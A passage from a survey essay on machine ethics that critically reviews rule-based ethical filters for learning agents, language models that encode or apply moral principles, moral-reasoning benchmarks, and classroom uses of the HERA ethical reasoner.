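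For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that calculates how much weight the moral rewards need for the best policy to also be the most ethical one. This agent carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes in which somebody fell in, and it pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time. It had also learned where the other person would fall in and went there to wait.

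Dargasz regards this as overfitting, since a robot in the real world wouldn't know where the next accident will happen or how long the victim can stay afloat. That is a fair criticism of waiting at the dangerous spot. But the reason-based robot pushed people when it could have waited, and its two rules can't encode that there is still time.

Another test shows the cost of leaving out probabilities. Dargasz started the robot 1,000 times in the conflict on the bridge, with a 50% chance that a collision would push the person in, and varied the chance that someone in the water would drown at each step:

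| Chance of drowning per step | Rescues | Pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The robot's policy is the same in all three rows. Dargasz counts this as an advantage when the risk rises from 10% to 11%, because such a small change shouldn't alter what a robot does. She admits that people may well object to the priority at 30%, and compares the problem to the charge that strict deontology is fanatical. The robot would make the same choice even if a rescue had almost no chance of success. In one version of Horty's theory, reasons can change the priorities between rules, but the robot uses fixed priorities.

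Adding an ethical filter to a finished policy can also make the agent useless, even if the filter works perfectly. Dargasz first trained the delivery policy without the filter, on a map with two bridges, one of them permanently blocked by a person. The policy learned to take the shorter route over the blocked bridge. When she switched the filter on, the robot kept trying to enter that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. After she retrained it with the filter on, it used the other bridge, made all 1,000 deliveries and pushed nobody.

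### GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend this design to almost any kind of AI agent, including language models. Dargasz is one of the co-authors. They argue that an agent with a single policy for both its task and its norms is hard to understand, challenge and verify. GRACE divides the work between three modules:

- The **Moral Module** applies default rules to the situation and works out which types of action are permissible, such as "report the risk of harm".
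- The **Decision-Making Module** contains the original agent. It chooses a concrete action that serves its task and belongs to a permissible type.
- The **Guard** checks the chosen action and blocks it if it doesn't belong to any permissible type.

A Moral Advisor outside the system gives the same kind of feedback as Dargasz's judge. The rules now contain variables, so one rule can protect any piece of private information.

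The example is an imaginary therapy assistant that runs on a language model. Jahn and colleagues stress that they aren't recommending such a product. The assistant starts with two rules: protect private information, and follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second rule has priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the Moral Module permits only actions that protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module adds a rule that foreseeable harm is a reason to report it, and ranks this rule above the privacy rule.

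The patient then sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The reporting rule defeats the privacy rule, but nobody has ranked the reporting rule against the rule about respecting the patient's wishes. The Moral Module therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or to respect the request, and the Decision-Making Module chooses. If that module decides to make a call, the Guard checks, for instance, that the number belongs to an emergency service.

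In this example, the symbolic rules leave the most important decision to the language model, even though GRACE was supposed to keep the model's reasoning separate from the moral reasoning. The advisor could correct a bad choice afterwards, but that might be too late for the patient. The privacy rule also disappears from the list of permissible types even if the assistant decides not to report anything. As described, the Guard requires an action to match only one permissible type, so it could let the assistant respect the patient's request and still give their location to someone with no role in the emergency.

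Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and are developing a full version. They report no measurements, but plan to test how much the moral guidance slows the agent down and hinders its task, how reliably the agent follows its norms, and how well the system learns from real human advisors.

### A vegan Pac-Man

*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) had already combined a learned policy with explicit rules. Its agent plays Pac-Man in a 20-by-11-square maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts. The agent gains 10 points per pellet and 500 for winning, and loses 1 point per step and 500 for colliding with a ghost. Eating one of two power pellets makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and the agent can then eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version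 forbids eating ghosts, which lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370.

The rules are written in defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules and exceptions can defeat weaker rules. A theorem prover called SPINdle applies the rules before each move. The main rule forbids eating ghosts, but Pac-Man can only go north, south, east or west, or stop, so other rules specify which moves count as eating a ghost. A move counts if a scared ghost is at most one square from where Pac-Man would end up, since the ghost might move there too.

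Suppose Pac-Man is at (2,3) and a scared ghost is at (2,4), the next square north. Going north or stopping would leave Pac-Man within one square of the ghost, so the supervisor forbids both. The other three moves are permissible if no walls block them, because they would leave him two squares away. The policy then picks the permissible move with the highest expected score.

In a narrow corridor with a scared ghost on each side, every move would be forbidden. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each action, it supposes that the action is obligatory and calculates

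score = number of rules applied − number of rules defeated

The method selects the action with the highest score. This always gives an answer, but it counts violations regardless of how serious or likely each one is, so it ranks two trivial violations as worse than one grave one.

The supervisor also logs what happens in each game. In a "vegetarian" version, which forbids eating the blue ghost but no other, Pac-Man sometimes broke the rule at first. Neufeld and colleagues used the log to write more rules, and Pac-Man then complied fully. The 2022 article adds permissions, duties that apply only after a violation, and rules that make it harder to win. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilds the supervisor in answer set programming, for an agent trained on 250 games, and tests it on 1,000 games. One of its rules forbids Pac-Man from stopping where a ghost could run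 into him and be eaten.

Dargasz's robot and the supervised Pac-Man both follow an explicit order of rules, and both have a filter. Dargasz sees two main differences. The first is that a programmer writes Pac-Man's rules, whereas the robot learns its rules from feedback. The second is that the supervisor handles only constraints, while the robot can abandon its delivery to save somebody. This slightly understates what the supervisor's logic can do, since it can express obligations as well as prohibitions. But the supervisor judges one move at a time, so it cannot plan a rescue that takes several steps.

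Later work by the Vienna group brings the norms back into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the supervisor while the agent learns. It tests this on a small Pac-Man game in which the agent has a duty to be "benevolent", and further rules have to link that duty to eating the ghost. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan train agents with penalties for violating norms, including duties that have exceptions or deadlines. The norms are still explicit, but the agent is again minimising a total penalty.

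### A governor for robot arms

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use a learned classifier instead of rules. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on ETHICS, a dataset of everyday actions labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The governor reads a description of the robot arm's task and calculates a risk:

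risk = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × (1 − the larger class probability) + 0.2 × (variance of the two probabilities)

Here p is the probability that the task is unsafe. If the risk reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

The second and third terms are meant to account for uncertainty, but they make no difference to the decision. With only two classes, both terms depend entirely on p, and the total always rises with p. Any threshold for the risk therefore gives the same decisions as some threshold for p alone.

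The classifier was right in 2,039 of 2,782 cases, about 73%. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable cases and missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, almost a third. During training, its error on new examples rose from about 0.55 to 1.75, while its error on the training examples fell to almost zero. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge the overfitting, but say it is consistent with the governor's purpose as a conservative safety filter. But a conservative filter would miss few dangerous tasks, and this one missed many. They also claim improved safety without much loss of efficiency, but give no figures for either. The tests used written descriptions of simulated tasks, and the printed algorithm outputs no reason for a decision beyond the score.

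### Facts, priorities and empty filters

None of these systems had to find the morally relevant facts in raw sensor data. The robot in the bridge simulation receives the fact that somebody is drowning as input, and Pac-Man receives the ghosts' locations. The robot-arm governor reads a sentence about the task, so it can't detect that a person has just stepped next to the arm. GRACE's Moral Module would have to make a yes-or-no judgment about whether a patient's self-harm is foreseeable, which is difficult even for a clinician. Dennis and Fisher's evidential reasoners for BDI agents were a response to the same difficulty.

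It is also unclear who should set the priorities. Dargasz wants to build a moral agent without first settling on the right ethics, and she admits that a judge with programmed views doesn't fit that aim. She would prefer human judges, perhaps chosen by a public procedure and helped by ethicists, but she warns that relying on popular opinion could amount to moral relativism. Neufeld and colleagues ask whether engineers have any right to make such choices. They designed the supervisor so that people can easily replace its norms, which makes mistakes easier to correct but doesn't determine who may correct them.

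Dargasz also says that reasons don't commit the robot to any one moral theory. This is true of reasons in general, but less true of her robot, which follows a fixed order of duties that ignores probabilities and the number of people affected. That is a moral position too, and most consequentialists would reject it.

Sometimes no action complies with all the rules. Dargasz's robot normally avoids this by dropping one of the conflicting obligations, but the published definition of a conflict compares obligations only two at a time. Suppose the robot has three possible actions and three constraints, each of which forbids a different action. Any two constraints leave one action open, so the robot detects no conflict, but all three together forbid every action and the filter leaves the robot nothing to do. The robot-arm governor can always choose its safe position, but that position isn't always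 safe for other people. If the arm is holding something heavy above a person, moving away could be the most dangerous action.

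## Language models as encoders of scenarios and readers of principles

A longstanding complaint about ethical reasoners is that a person must write the scenario, and that person's choices can determine the verdict before the program runs. In HERA's footbridge case, for example, adding a variable is enough to make the program permit the push. Singh called for an input parser to turn real situations into maxims, but her system has none. Researchers have since tried language models in two roles. In some studies, the model writes the formal encoding and a solver checks it. In others, the model applies a principle stated in plain words, without a formal encoding.

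### One drone and three principles

In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) applied three principles to the same dilemmas and then listed the points where the encoder had relied on their own judgment. They describe each scenario as a list of facts, each with two opposite values, such as "humans safe" and "humans harmed". A decision leads to an event that changes some of the facts, and the encoder marks each resulting fact as positive or negative.

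In the main example, a military drone is on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. The launcher fires a missile at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can block the missile, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can destroy the launcher, which saves the factory and the drone but lets the missile harm the civilians.

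| Principle | Block the missile | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, without a ranking of humans and goods | undetermined | undetermined |
| Utilitarian, with humans ranked above goods | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Deontological | acceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect | unacceptable | depends on how harms and goods are compared |

Each row depends on something the encoder entered. The deontological principle permits both decisions because the encoder labelled both as good. The utilitarian principle gives no verdict without the ranking, which does not account for amounts, so a slight injury to one civilian would outweigh the loss of any number of factories.

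Double effect rejects blocking the missile because the drone's destruction, encoded as a negative fact, is the means of saving the civilians. If the encoder treated the loss of a machine as neutral, the principle would accept blocking the missile. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake.

The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on a technical choice. The encoder states which single harms are proportionate to which single goods. Here, harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. To compare whole sets of facts, the program can use either of two rules:

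- **Each for one:** every harm must be proportionate to at least one of the goods.
- **One for each:** every good must have at least one harm that is proportionate to it.

Destroying the launcher passes under "each for one", because saving the factory justifies the harm. It fails under "one for each", because no harm on the list is proportionate to keeping the drone undamaged. Both rules have odd results. "Each for one" never adds harms together, so a hundred harms pass if each would pass alone. Under "one for each", an encoder could reverse the verdict by adding a trivial harm, such as some wasted fuel. That harm would be proportionate to every good, so the action would pass regardless of the harm to the civilians.

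Bonnemains and colleagues also find subjectivity in the choice of sensors and facts, and in labels such as "good". For example, reporting a criminal and reporting somebody in 1945 may deserve different labels. They don't claim to remove this subjectivity. They think the advantage of a formal model is that it shows where each judgment enters, so a critic can object to a particular line of the encoding.

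### A model writes the encoding and a solver checks it

A language model can write this kind of input from ordinary prose. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used one to collect dilemmas from the novels *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* as training material for another model. To exclude cases with an easy compromise, they passed each encoded dilemma to Z3, a solver that looks for a way to make a set of statements all true.

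The prompt gives the model a passage and asks it to find the moral dilemmas. For each one, the model declares true-or-false variables for the key facts, states the situation as a premise, and writes one or more statements for each of two competing duties. The prompt adds that the duties should exclude each other when possible, for instance by requiring X and not X. Z3 then checks three things:

1. The premise and duty A can be true together.
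2. The premise and duty B can be true together.
3. The premise and both duties cannot all be true together.

The prompt includes an example in which a man steals bread for his sister's starving child:

| Part | Encoding |
|---|---|
| Premise | child starving ∧ ¬legal means ∧ bread stolen |
| Duty A (compassion) | child starving → bread stolen |
| Duty B (obeying the law) | ¬bread stolen |

This example fails the second check because the premise already states that the man stole the bread, and duty B requires that he didn't. If the encoder deletes "bread stolen" from the premise, the example passes all three checks, because the man can then feed the child or obey the law but not both.

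Z3 catches the same kind of mistake in the model's output. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used 130 invented dilemmas for comparison, and 101 passed. Of the other 29, 20 had compatible duties, eight had one duty that could not be true given the premise, and one had a syntax error in its encoding. Of the 185 dilemmas from the novels, 156 passed.

As De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge, Z3 checks the encoding and not the story, so it can't detect when the encoding leaves out something important. In the repaired bread example, neither duty includes the variable for legal means. If the man had money, he could buy the bread and there would be no dilemma, but Z3 would still report one. The third check is also easier to pass than it looks, because the prompt asks the model for duties that contradict each other.

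Z3 doesn't choose between the duties either. Both are hard constraints, so the encoding can't express that preventing serious harm outweighs keeping a promise. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest using weighted constraints instead. A person or model would then have to supply the weights, as the encoder does in HERA.

When a language model does the encoding, researchers can use any written story, and nobody has to prepare 185 dilemmas by hand. Readers can still trace part of how the verdict was reached, because the finished encoding is readable and Z3 gives the same result each time it runs on that encoding. But the encoding doesn't record why the model picked these two duties and these variables, and the model might pick others on another run.

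### Principles from philosophy, facts from data

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) start from action plans of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". Philosophers supply principles of universalisation, utility and autonomy. Each principle, combined with an action plan, implies a "test proposition", a claim about the world that must be true for the plan to be ethical. Machine learning and observation then determine whether it is true.

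This division is meant to avoid deriving an "ought" from an "is". Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter and soon repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks. They also object to training on ethicists' verdicts, which is the Andersons' approach, because experiments have found ethicists' intuitions as vulnerable to bias as other people's. In their scheme, data about what people value can matter only as facts to which a principle applies.

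By this standard, the model that read the novels had too large a role. It supplied the facts, but it also determined which duties were at stake, which is a moral judgment learned from text. In a stricter design, the model would supply only the facts, and people would determine which duties applied.

Some test propositions would still be hard to settle with data. For Kant's false promise, the proposition might be that lenders would still believe promises to repay if everyone who needed money made them falsely. Nobody can observe that situation. Data on how trust declines as fraud spreads would help, but somebody would have to extrapolate from them to the case where everyone lies.

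### Consistency without better judgment

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then trained a small language model, with about four billion effective parameters, on the 156 dilemmas. They paired each dilemma with five theories: Kantian, utilitarian, virtue, care and social contract ethics. For each of the 780 combinations, the model wrote eight answers arguing from the assigned theory. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, in both orders, and training rewarded those it judged to be better arguments. They hoped that learning to argue better would also improve the model's judgments.

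They tested this on dilemmas from other sources:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Model sides with the narrator of a conflict, whichever party is narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the right moral of a fable from five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

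The model became more consistent, in that its verdict depended less on the order of the options. By the other measures, its judgment stayed about the same or got slightly worse. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for clear verdicts learns to reach one, and that the user's premises are the easiest to use.

The figures for framing are the least certain. When a larger model graded the same answers, the share that accepted the user's framing was 54.3% before training and 58.6% after, which matched the first grader's results only in the direction of change. The experiment also used a single small model and trained each version only once. Even so, it is a useful warning for anyone who evaluates ethical reasoners by their stability, because a program that always permits the first action in alphabetical order would also be unaffected by reordering.

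### Applying a theory stated in plain words

A language model can also apply ethical principles without a formal encoding. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models do this for five moral theories, using 150 scenarios, 30 for each theory. The model receives a scenario, the name of a theory and a one-paragraph definition of it, and has to give its reasoning and a decision.

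Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, with weights from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for an essential point. Another language model then judged separately whether the answer met each criterion. A perfect score of 100 requires meeting all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones. The main results concern the models' "thinking traces", the text they produce before the final answer.

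The 14 models averaged 65.9 on Kantian deontology and 64.8 on act utilitarianism. They averaged lower on virtue ethics, at 58.0, and on David Gauthier's contractarianism, at 56.7, which derives morality from the rules that self-interested bargainers would accept. Scores on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, ranged from 41.3 to 72.

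Chiu and colleagues suggest that Kantian and utilitarian reasoning may be more common in the academic literature, or that training may favour it. But each theory had its own criteria, so the experts may have set a higher standard for some theories than for others. Comparisons between models are also uncertain, because several companies release only summaries of their models' thinking. Gemini models whose thinking was available only in summary had the lowest scores on virtue ethics (27.9) and contractarianism (27.3).

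The encoder's choices remain even when a principle is stated in plain words. The definition of "Benthamite" utilitarianism allows well-being to mean happiness, satisfied preferences, fulfilled needs or something else. When Berreby and colleagues changed the definition of the good, their utilitarian doctor chose a different treatment. The Benthamite definition leaves the choice of meaning to the language model, whose output may not mention it.

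### From a value to a rule

Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, divide moral reasoning into two steps and test them separately. Given a scenario and an abstract value, such as loyalty, the model first derives a precept, a rule for that situation. It then decides whether the consequences of an action satisfy or contradict the precept. In one scenario, a terminally ill patient asks a doctor for help to die. From the value of sanctity, the model derives the precept that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life, then concludes that helping the patient would violate it.

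In the AMAeval benchmark, models grade existing arguments for each step and write their own. Deriving a precept was the harder step. When grading, the best model for each step matched the human label 41.6% of the time for arguments about precepts and 70.7% for arguments about actions. This comparison exaggerates the difference because arguments about precepts have five possible labels and arguments about actions have two.

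The models' own arguments allow a fairer comparison, because each is either right or wrong. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, the best model overall, scored 70.1% on deriving precepts and 96.7% on applying them. All but one of the 18 models did better at applying precepts than at deriving them. However, a trained classifier graded these arguments, and it had agreed with human graders on only 75% of test examples. Galatolo and colleagues also left out models trained to reason at length, so the scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

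The difference is still plausible. Dyoub and colleagues had the same difficulty with their chatbot's code of ethics. Once somebody has turned the value into a precise rule, applying it is comparatively easy.

### Does naming a theory help?

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested whether a moral theory in the prompt improves a model's judgments. They combined four lists of values with eight theories and tried every pair on two models. The best pair joined the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of universal values with care ethics, which emphasises empathy and relationships. They then compared this pair with other prompts on 12 models and four sets of labelled moral questions. The gains in accuracy over asking for an answer alone were:

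| Prompt | Gain |
|---|---|
| Give reasons, then answer | 3.6% |
| Use Schwartz's values and care ethics | 3.7% |
| Reason from first principles | 7.3% |

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that explicit moral structure helps. But in their results, asking for reasons did nearly as well, which suggests that the theory itself added almost nothing. The comparison also favored care ethics, which they had selected for its high score on the same four sets of questions. The instruction that worked best, to reason from first principles, doesn't name a moral theory.

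Accuracy here means agreement with the labels in the data, which don't record what care ethics implies. A model could apply the theory perfectly and still be marked wrong wherever the theory's implications differ from the judgments of the people who wrote the labels. The experiment therefore measures whether a theory is useful as a prompt, not whether the model followed it.

### What replaces the trace

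With a language model, a user can enter any situation they can describe in plain words, including ones that no framework's format could hold, but they have no formula to inspect. When HERA forbids an action, a user can find the condition that failed, and running the program again will give the same answer. A language model may change its verdict because someone swapped the options, as the small model sometimes did.

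The model's written reasoning is the obvious substitute for a trace, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. Chiu and colleagues compared models' scores for thinking traces with their scores for final answers. The correlation was only 0.21, or 0.47 after adjusting for length, and neither figure was statistically significant. A model's score for its visible reasoning is therefore a weak guide to the quality of its final answer. Because the comparison covers whole models, it can't show whether any particular answer followed from the reasoning before it.

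### Are the models bad, or the criteria?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, challenge the pessimistic findings. They re-examine the main part of *MoReBench*, whose criteria are meant to be neutral between moral theories, and argue that models score low on it largely because of how it tests them.

Because the philosophers had written lists of criteria and the models had written essays, Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists too. On 100 cases, the lists by three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers' lists contained, although the same models' essays scored only 68.2 to 71.9. Writing an essay requires selecting and organising considerations, so leaving one out doesn't show that the model is unaware of it.

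This supports the claim that models can identify moral considerations, but it is weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Four much smaller models covered 81.2% to 86.2%, almost as much as the leading ones, although their essays were clearly worse, so listing considerations seems to be the easy part of the task.

Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the criteria are too specific. The philosophers were asked for criteria that most good answers would meet. Yet in a case about a climber named Alex who shows signs of altitude sickness, one criterion requires the answer to identify Alex as the strongest climber, which a sensible answer could easily omit. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find such criteria and propose more general versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed. This process changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

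More general criteria are easier to meet, so some rise in scores was inevitable. The two models that revised the criteria were also among the 13 scored with them. The revised benchmark hardly distinguishes between models. Gemma 3, with four billion parameters, scores 89.0, and the far larger Claude Opus 4.6 scores 90.2. Either small models are nearly as good at moral reasoning as large ones, or the revised criteria no longer detect the difference.

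Zhu and Lazar add that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether a score of 60% is good or bad. Chiu and colleagues had collected a small one. They asked trained philosophers to write careful arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the cases, with one group defending one option and a second group the other. On a scale where a perfect answer scores 1, the groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55. A model's low score on these criteria is therefore not good evidence that it reasons worse than an expert.

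## Use in teaching and in studies with people

Ethical reasoners are useful in classrooms and psychology experiments, and HERA has been used in both. A student who encodes a scenario has to decide whom an action affects and what the agent wants. The student can then change one entry and see whether the verdict changes. A psychologist can present a robot's verdict to people and measure how they react.

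In 2024 the University of Edinburgh ran a session in which students worked through two HERA examples in Python notebooks. The first was Winfield's robot, which dithers between two people in danger. The second was about a gift of flowers and used a separate scenario format, the Kantian causal agency model. The students then had to encode two of Kant's cases, suicide and the false promise.

### Means and ends in HERA

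Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, designed this format for Kant's rule that one must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. (Singh's system encodes his other well-known test, about universal laws.) It keeps the actions, consequences and equations of HERA's original format but replaces the utilities and intentions with three lists:

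- the people who count morally, including the agent;
- the goals of each action;
- the effects on people, such as "Alice's happiness affects Alice positively".

An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none of its goals affects them negatively. For means, Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions:

- **Reading 1:** the action treats a person as a means if it causes something that affects them and that in turn causes one of the goals.
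- **Reading 2:** the action treats a person as a means if it causes anything that affects them.

"Causes" refers to HERA's but-for test. An action is permissible if, for every person p,

Means(p) → End(p)

In other words, the action must treat everyone it uses as a means as an end too.

In the flower example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is. The model has two equations:

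alice_happy := give_flowers
celia_happy := alice_happy

Bob's only goal is Celia's happiness. Alice's happiness affects Alice and causes Celia's, so Bob uses Alice as a means on either reading. None of his goals benefits Alice, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and the gift is impermissible. If the student adds "alice_happy" to Bob's goals, the gift becomes permissible, although his action and its results stay the same. The utilitarian principle and double effect permit the gift in both versions.

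Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge how demanding this is. A passenger in a taxi would have to want the driver to earn money, and someone who fights off a murderer would have to want something good for the murderer, such as staying out of jail.

### Where the Kantian encoding is lenient

In other cases the Kantian principle is less strict than double effect. Double effect, strictly applied, forbids amputating Bob's leg to save his life, because the amputation harms him and is a means to his survival. The Kantian principle permits it because the goal is Bob's survival, which benefits him.

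That verdict is sensible for surgery, but the same reasoning also permits the care robot to lie to Mr Smith. His false belief is bad for him and is a means to his health, but the lie is permitted because his health is the robot's goal. Kant would probably have disagreed, since he objected to lying even to a murderer.

The definition also doesn't weigh the benefit against the harm. Suppose somebody pushes the man off the footbridge to save the five, but also wants the town to honour the dead man as a hero, and the encoder lists the honour as good for him. One of the goals benefits the man and his death isn't itself a goal, so under the definition the push treats him as an end and is permissible.

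Whether the bystander may throw the switch depends on which reading is used, and Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice to whoever builds the model. On Reading 1, the bystander may throw it, because the lone worker's death doesn't cause anybody's survival. On Reading 2, throwing the switch uses the worker as a means simply because it causes his death, and it is impermissible because no goal benefits him.

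Even on Reading 1, the verdict depends on which event the encoder marks as affecting a person negatively. That event can be the action itself, and the action always causes its own goals. If the encoder writes that *throwing the switch* affects the worker negatively, rather than that his death does, he becomes a means and the action becomes impermissible. A student could easily make this change without noticing that it matters.

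### The false promise

In the case that the students had to encode themselves, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends to keep it forever. In the file format that Lindner and Bentzen use, a solution looks like this:

```
{
"actions": ["borrow"],
"background": [],
"consequences": ["bob_keeps_money"],
"patients": ["Alice", "Bob"],
"mechanisms": {"bob_keeps_money": "borrow"},
"affects": {"borrow": [["Bob", "+"], ["Alice", "-"]],
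            "bob_keeps_money": [["Bob", "+"], ["Alice", "-"]]},
"goals": {"borrow": ["bob_keeps_money"]}
}
```

The "mechanisms" are the equations, and "background" is for outside circumstances, which aren't needed in this case. The student can use HERA to check separately whether Bob treats Alice as a means (true) and as an end (false), and then whether the action is permissible (false). Neither condition for treating Alice as an end is met, because no goal benefits her and Bob's goal harms her.

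The encoding contains no promise, however. "Borrow" is only a name, and HERA would give the same verdict if the student changed it to "steal". *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (2023) summarises the usual account, on which a false promise is wrong because it deceives somebody and puts them in a situation they haven't consented to. The format has no entry for deception or consent. The equation and Bob's goal would be the same even if Alice knew that Bob would keep the money and gladly let him have it. The student could get a different verdict only by changing the effects on Alice or Bob's goal. A teacher might find this gap more useful than the correct verdict, because it makes students ask what was wrong with the promise.

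In Lindner and Bentzen's model of the suicide exercise, Bob's death is his goal, but it doesn't affect him, because he no longer exists to benefit from it. He is therefore a means and not an end. Their trolley model, however, lists a person's death as affecting that person negatively. If Bob's death were listed the same way, HERA would reach the same verdict for a different reason.

### Duties to help, and what Kant scholars say

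Kant also thought that people have a duty to help others. The principle described so far permits Bob to stand by while Alice drowns, because he isn't using her for anything. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which requires choosing, among the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob must then rescue Alice. But because this principle considers only how many people benefit and not how much each of them gains, a lifeguard would have to give ice cream to two children instead of saving one swimmer.

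They found no satisfactory encoding for another of Kant's examples, a man who neglects his talents to enjoy himself. Becoming a great artist and being lazy both benefit only him, so neither principle can distinguish them.

Students who learn Kant from a program should know that many Kant scholars would object to the whole approach. In Philosophy Talk's *Kant on Lying to Robots, Part II*, a philosopher describes asking three of them about a puzzle on lying, which assumed that Kant's theory was a formula for working out what is right or wrong. All three implied that this misrepresented Kant, and Allen Wood and Eric Wilson rejected the idea of a formula. Lindner and Bentzen offer a reconstruction of Kant's central ideas without claiming to have interpreted him correctly, and hope that it will help people compare moral views on difficult cases.

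### A course in building ethical agents

The Edinburgh students used an existing library. Nancy Green's undergraduates, who were majoring in computer science, had to build an agent of their own. Green (2021), in *An AI Ethics Course Highlighting Explicit Ethical Agents*, gives the pilot course five objectives:

1. Learn about the ethical effects that AI systems might have.
2. Learn some ethical theories and professional codes, and use them to analyse AI systems.
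3. Learn the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents.
4. Learn how researchers have built explicit ones.
5. Build an explicit ethical agent for a simple application, and explain the ethical approach behind it.

The third objective comes from Moor's classification. The course also covered the ethics of healthcare and warfare, emotion modelling, cultural norms, and "AI rebels", agents that can refuse to obey.

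For their projects, students built agents such as a daycare robot, a companion for elderly people, a delivery drone, a bank guard, a lifeguard and a bartender. They wrote the agents in Prolog, a logic programming language, or as if-then rules, so that people could read the ethical reasoning. They could use any theory from the course, and their choices included Ross's duties, the principles of bioethics that the Andersons also used, and rule utilitarianism.

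The pandemic moved class discussions online, where students posted at different times and were less engaged than they had been in person. It also caused outside speakers on data science and machine learning to be cancelled, which left the course short of material on systems that learn. Students who didn't know Prolog were limited to simple if-then rules. Green wants to give later classes either more background in logic programming or a more expressive rule language.

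Green had assumed that students would enjoy exploring an ethical theory by quickly building a prototype. Next time, she would require them to rebuild each agent under different theories and summarise what each one implies. This seems a clear improvement, because students who build an agent with only one theory might not see how much the theory matters. Suppose a student's robot bartender refuses to serve drunk customers because it must not harm them. A second version based on respect for autonomy would need information about whether the customer is still able to decide, which the first version never recorded. The student would learn that the list of facts in a scenario already favours some theories over others.

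### Do students learn from this?

Benzmüller and colleagues also designed LogiKEy to help beginners learn the logic of obligation quickly through hands-on work, and they supply a library of encoded logics that students can copy and change. As evidence of the method's practical relevance, they cite successful student projects at bachelor's, master's and doctoral level. Singh's bachelor's thesis on Kant shows how much a good student can achieve, but it also shows a risk. Isabelle accepted the proof about lying without using its central premise, and a student who sees a proof succeed may not check why.

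Other courses are broadly similar. A 2019 lab sheet from the University of Freiburg refers students to both HERA and the programming guide for Furhat, a social robot. *Introducing Ethical Thinking About Autonomous Vehicles Into an AI Course* describes a one-week ethics module, developed by a computer scientist and a philosopher, on how self-driving cars should behave in accidents. Ready-made examples could help teachers as well as students. Many instructors of technical courses feel unprepared to teach ethics, according to a paper co-written by Chaspari, of the University of Colorado Boulder.

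There is little evidence that students learn from building or using ethical reasoners. The Edinburgh slides contain exercises but no results. Green's evaluation is qualitative and consists mainly of her own impressions, along with a student's comment that the topics were "interesting and thought-provoking". Benzmüller and colleagues' examples are successes that the developers selected, so they show what able students can produce with close supervision but not how many others struggled or gave up.

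None of these sources compares students who encoded a dilemma with students who only discussed it. A teacher could do so fairly easily by giving both groups a new case and counting the relevant facts and objections each group finds. The comparison would test the main argument for such courses, that writing a principle precisely enough for a computer to run makes students notice what it leaves out.

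### Arguing with a robot about a lie

Lindner and his colleagues also used HERA's robot, Immanuel, to study how people respond to a machine that makes moral judgments. Immanuel is a 3D-printed head that can speak and move its eyes and jaw. In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), participants talked with it about whether a lie was permissible, in an earlier version of the Mr Smith case. Immanuel first said it was uncertain, then disagreed with whatever view the participant held, and finally asked for a justification.

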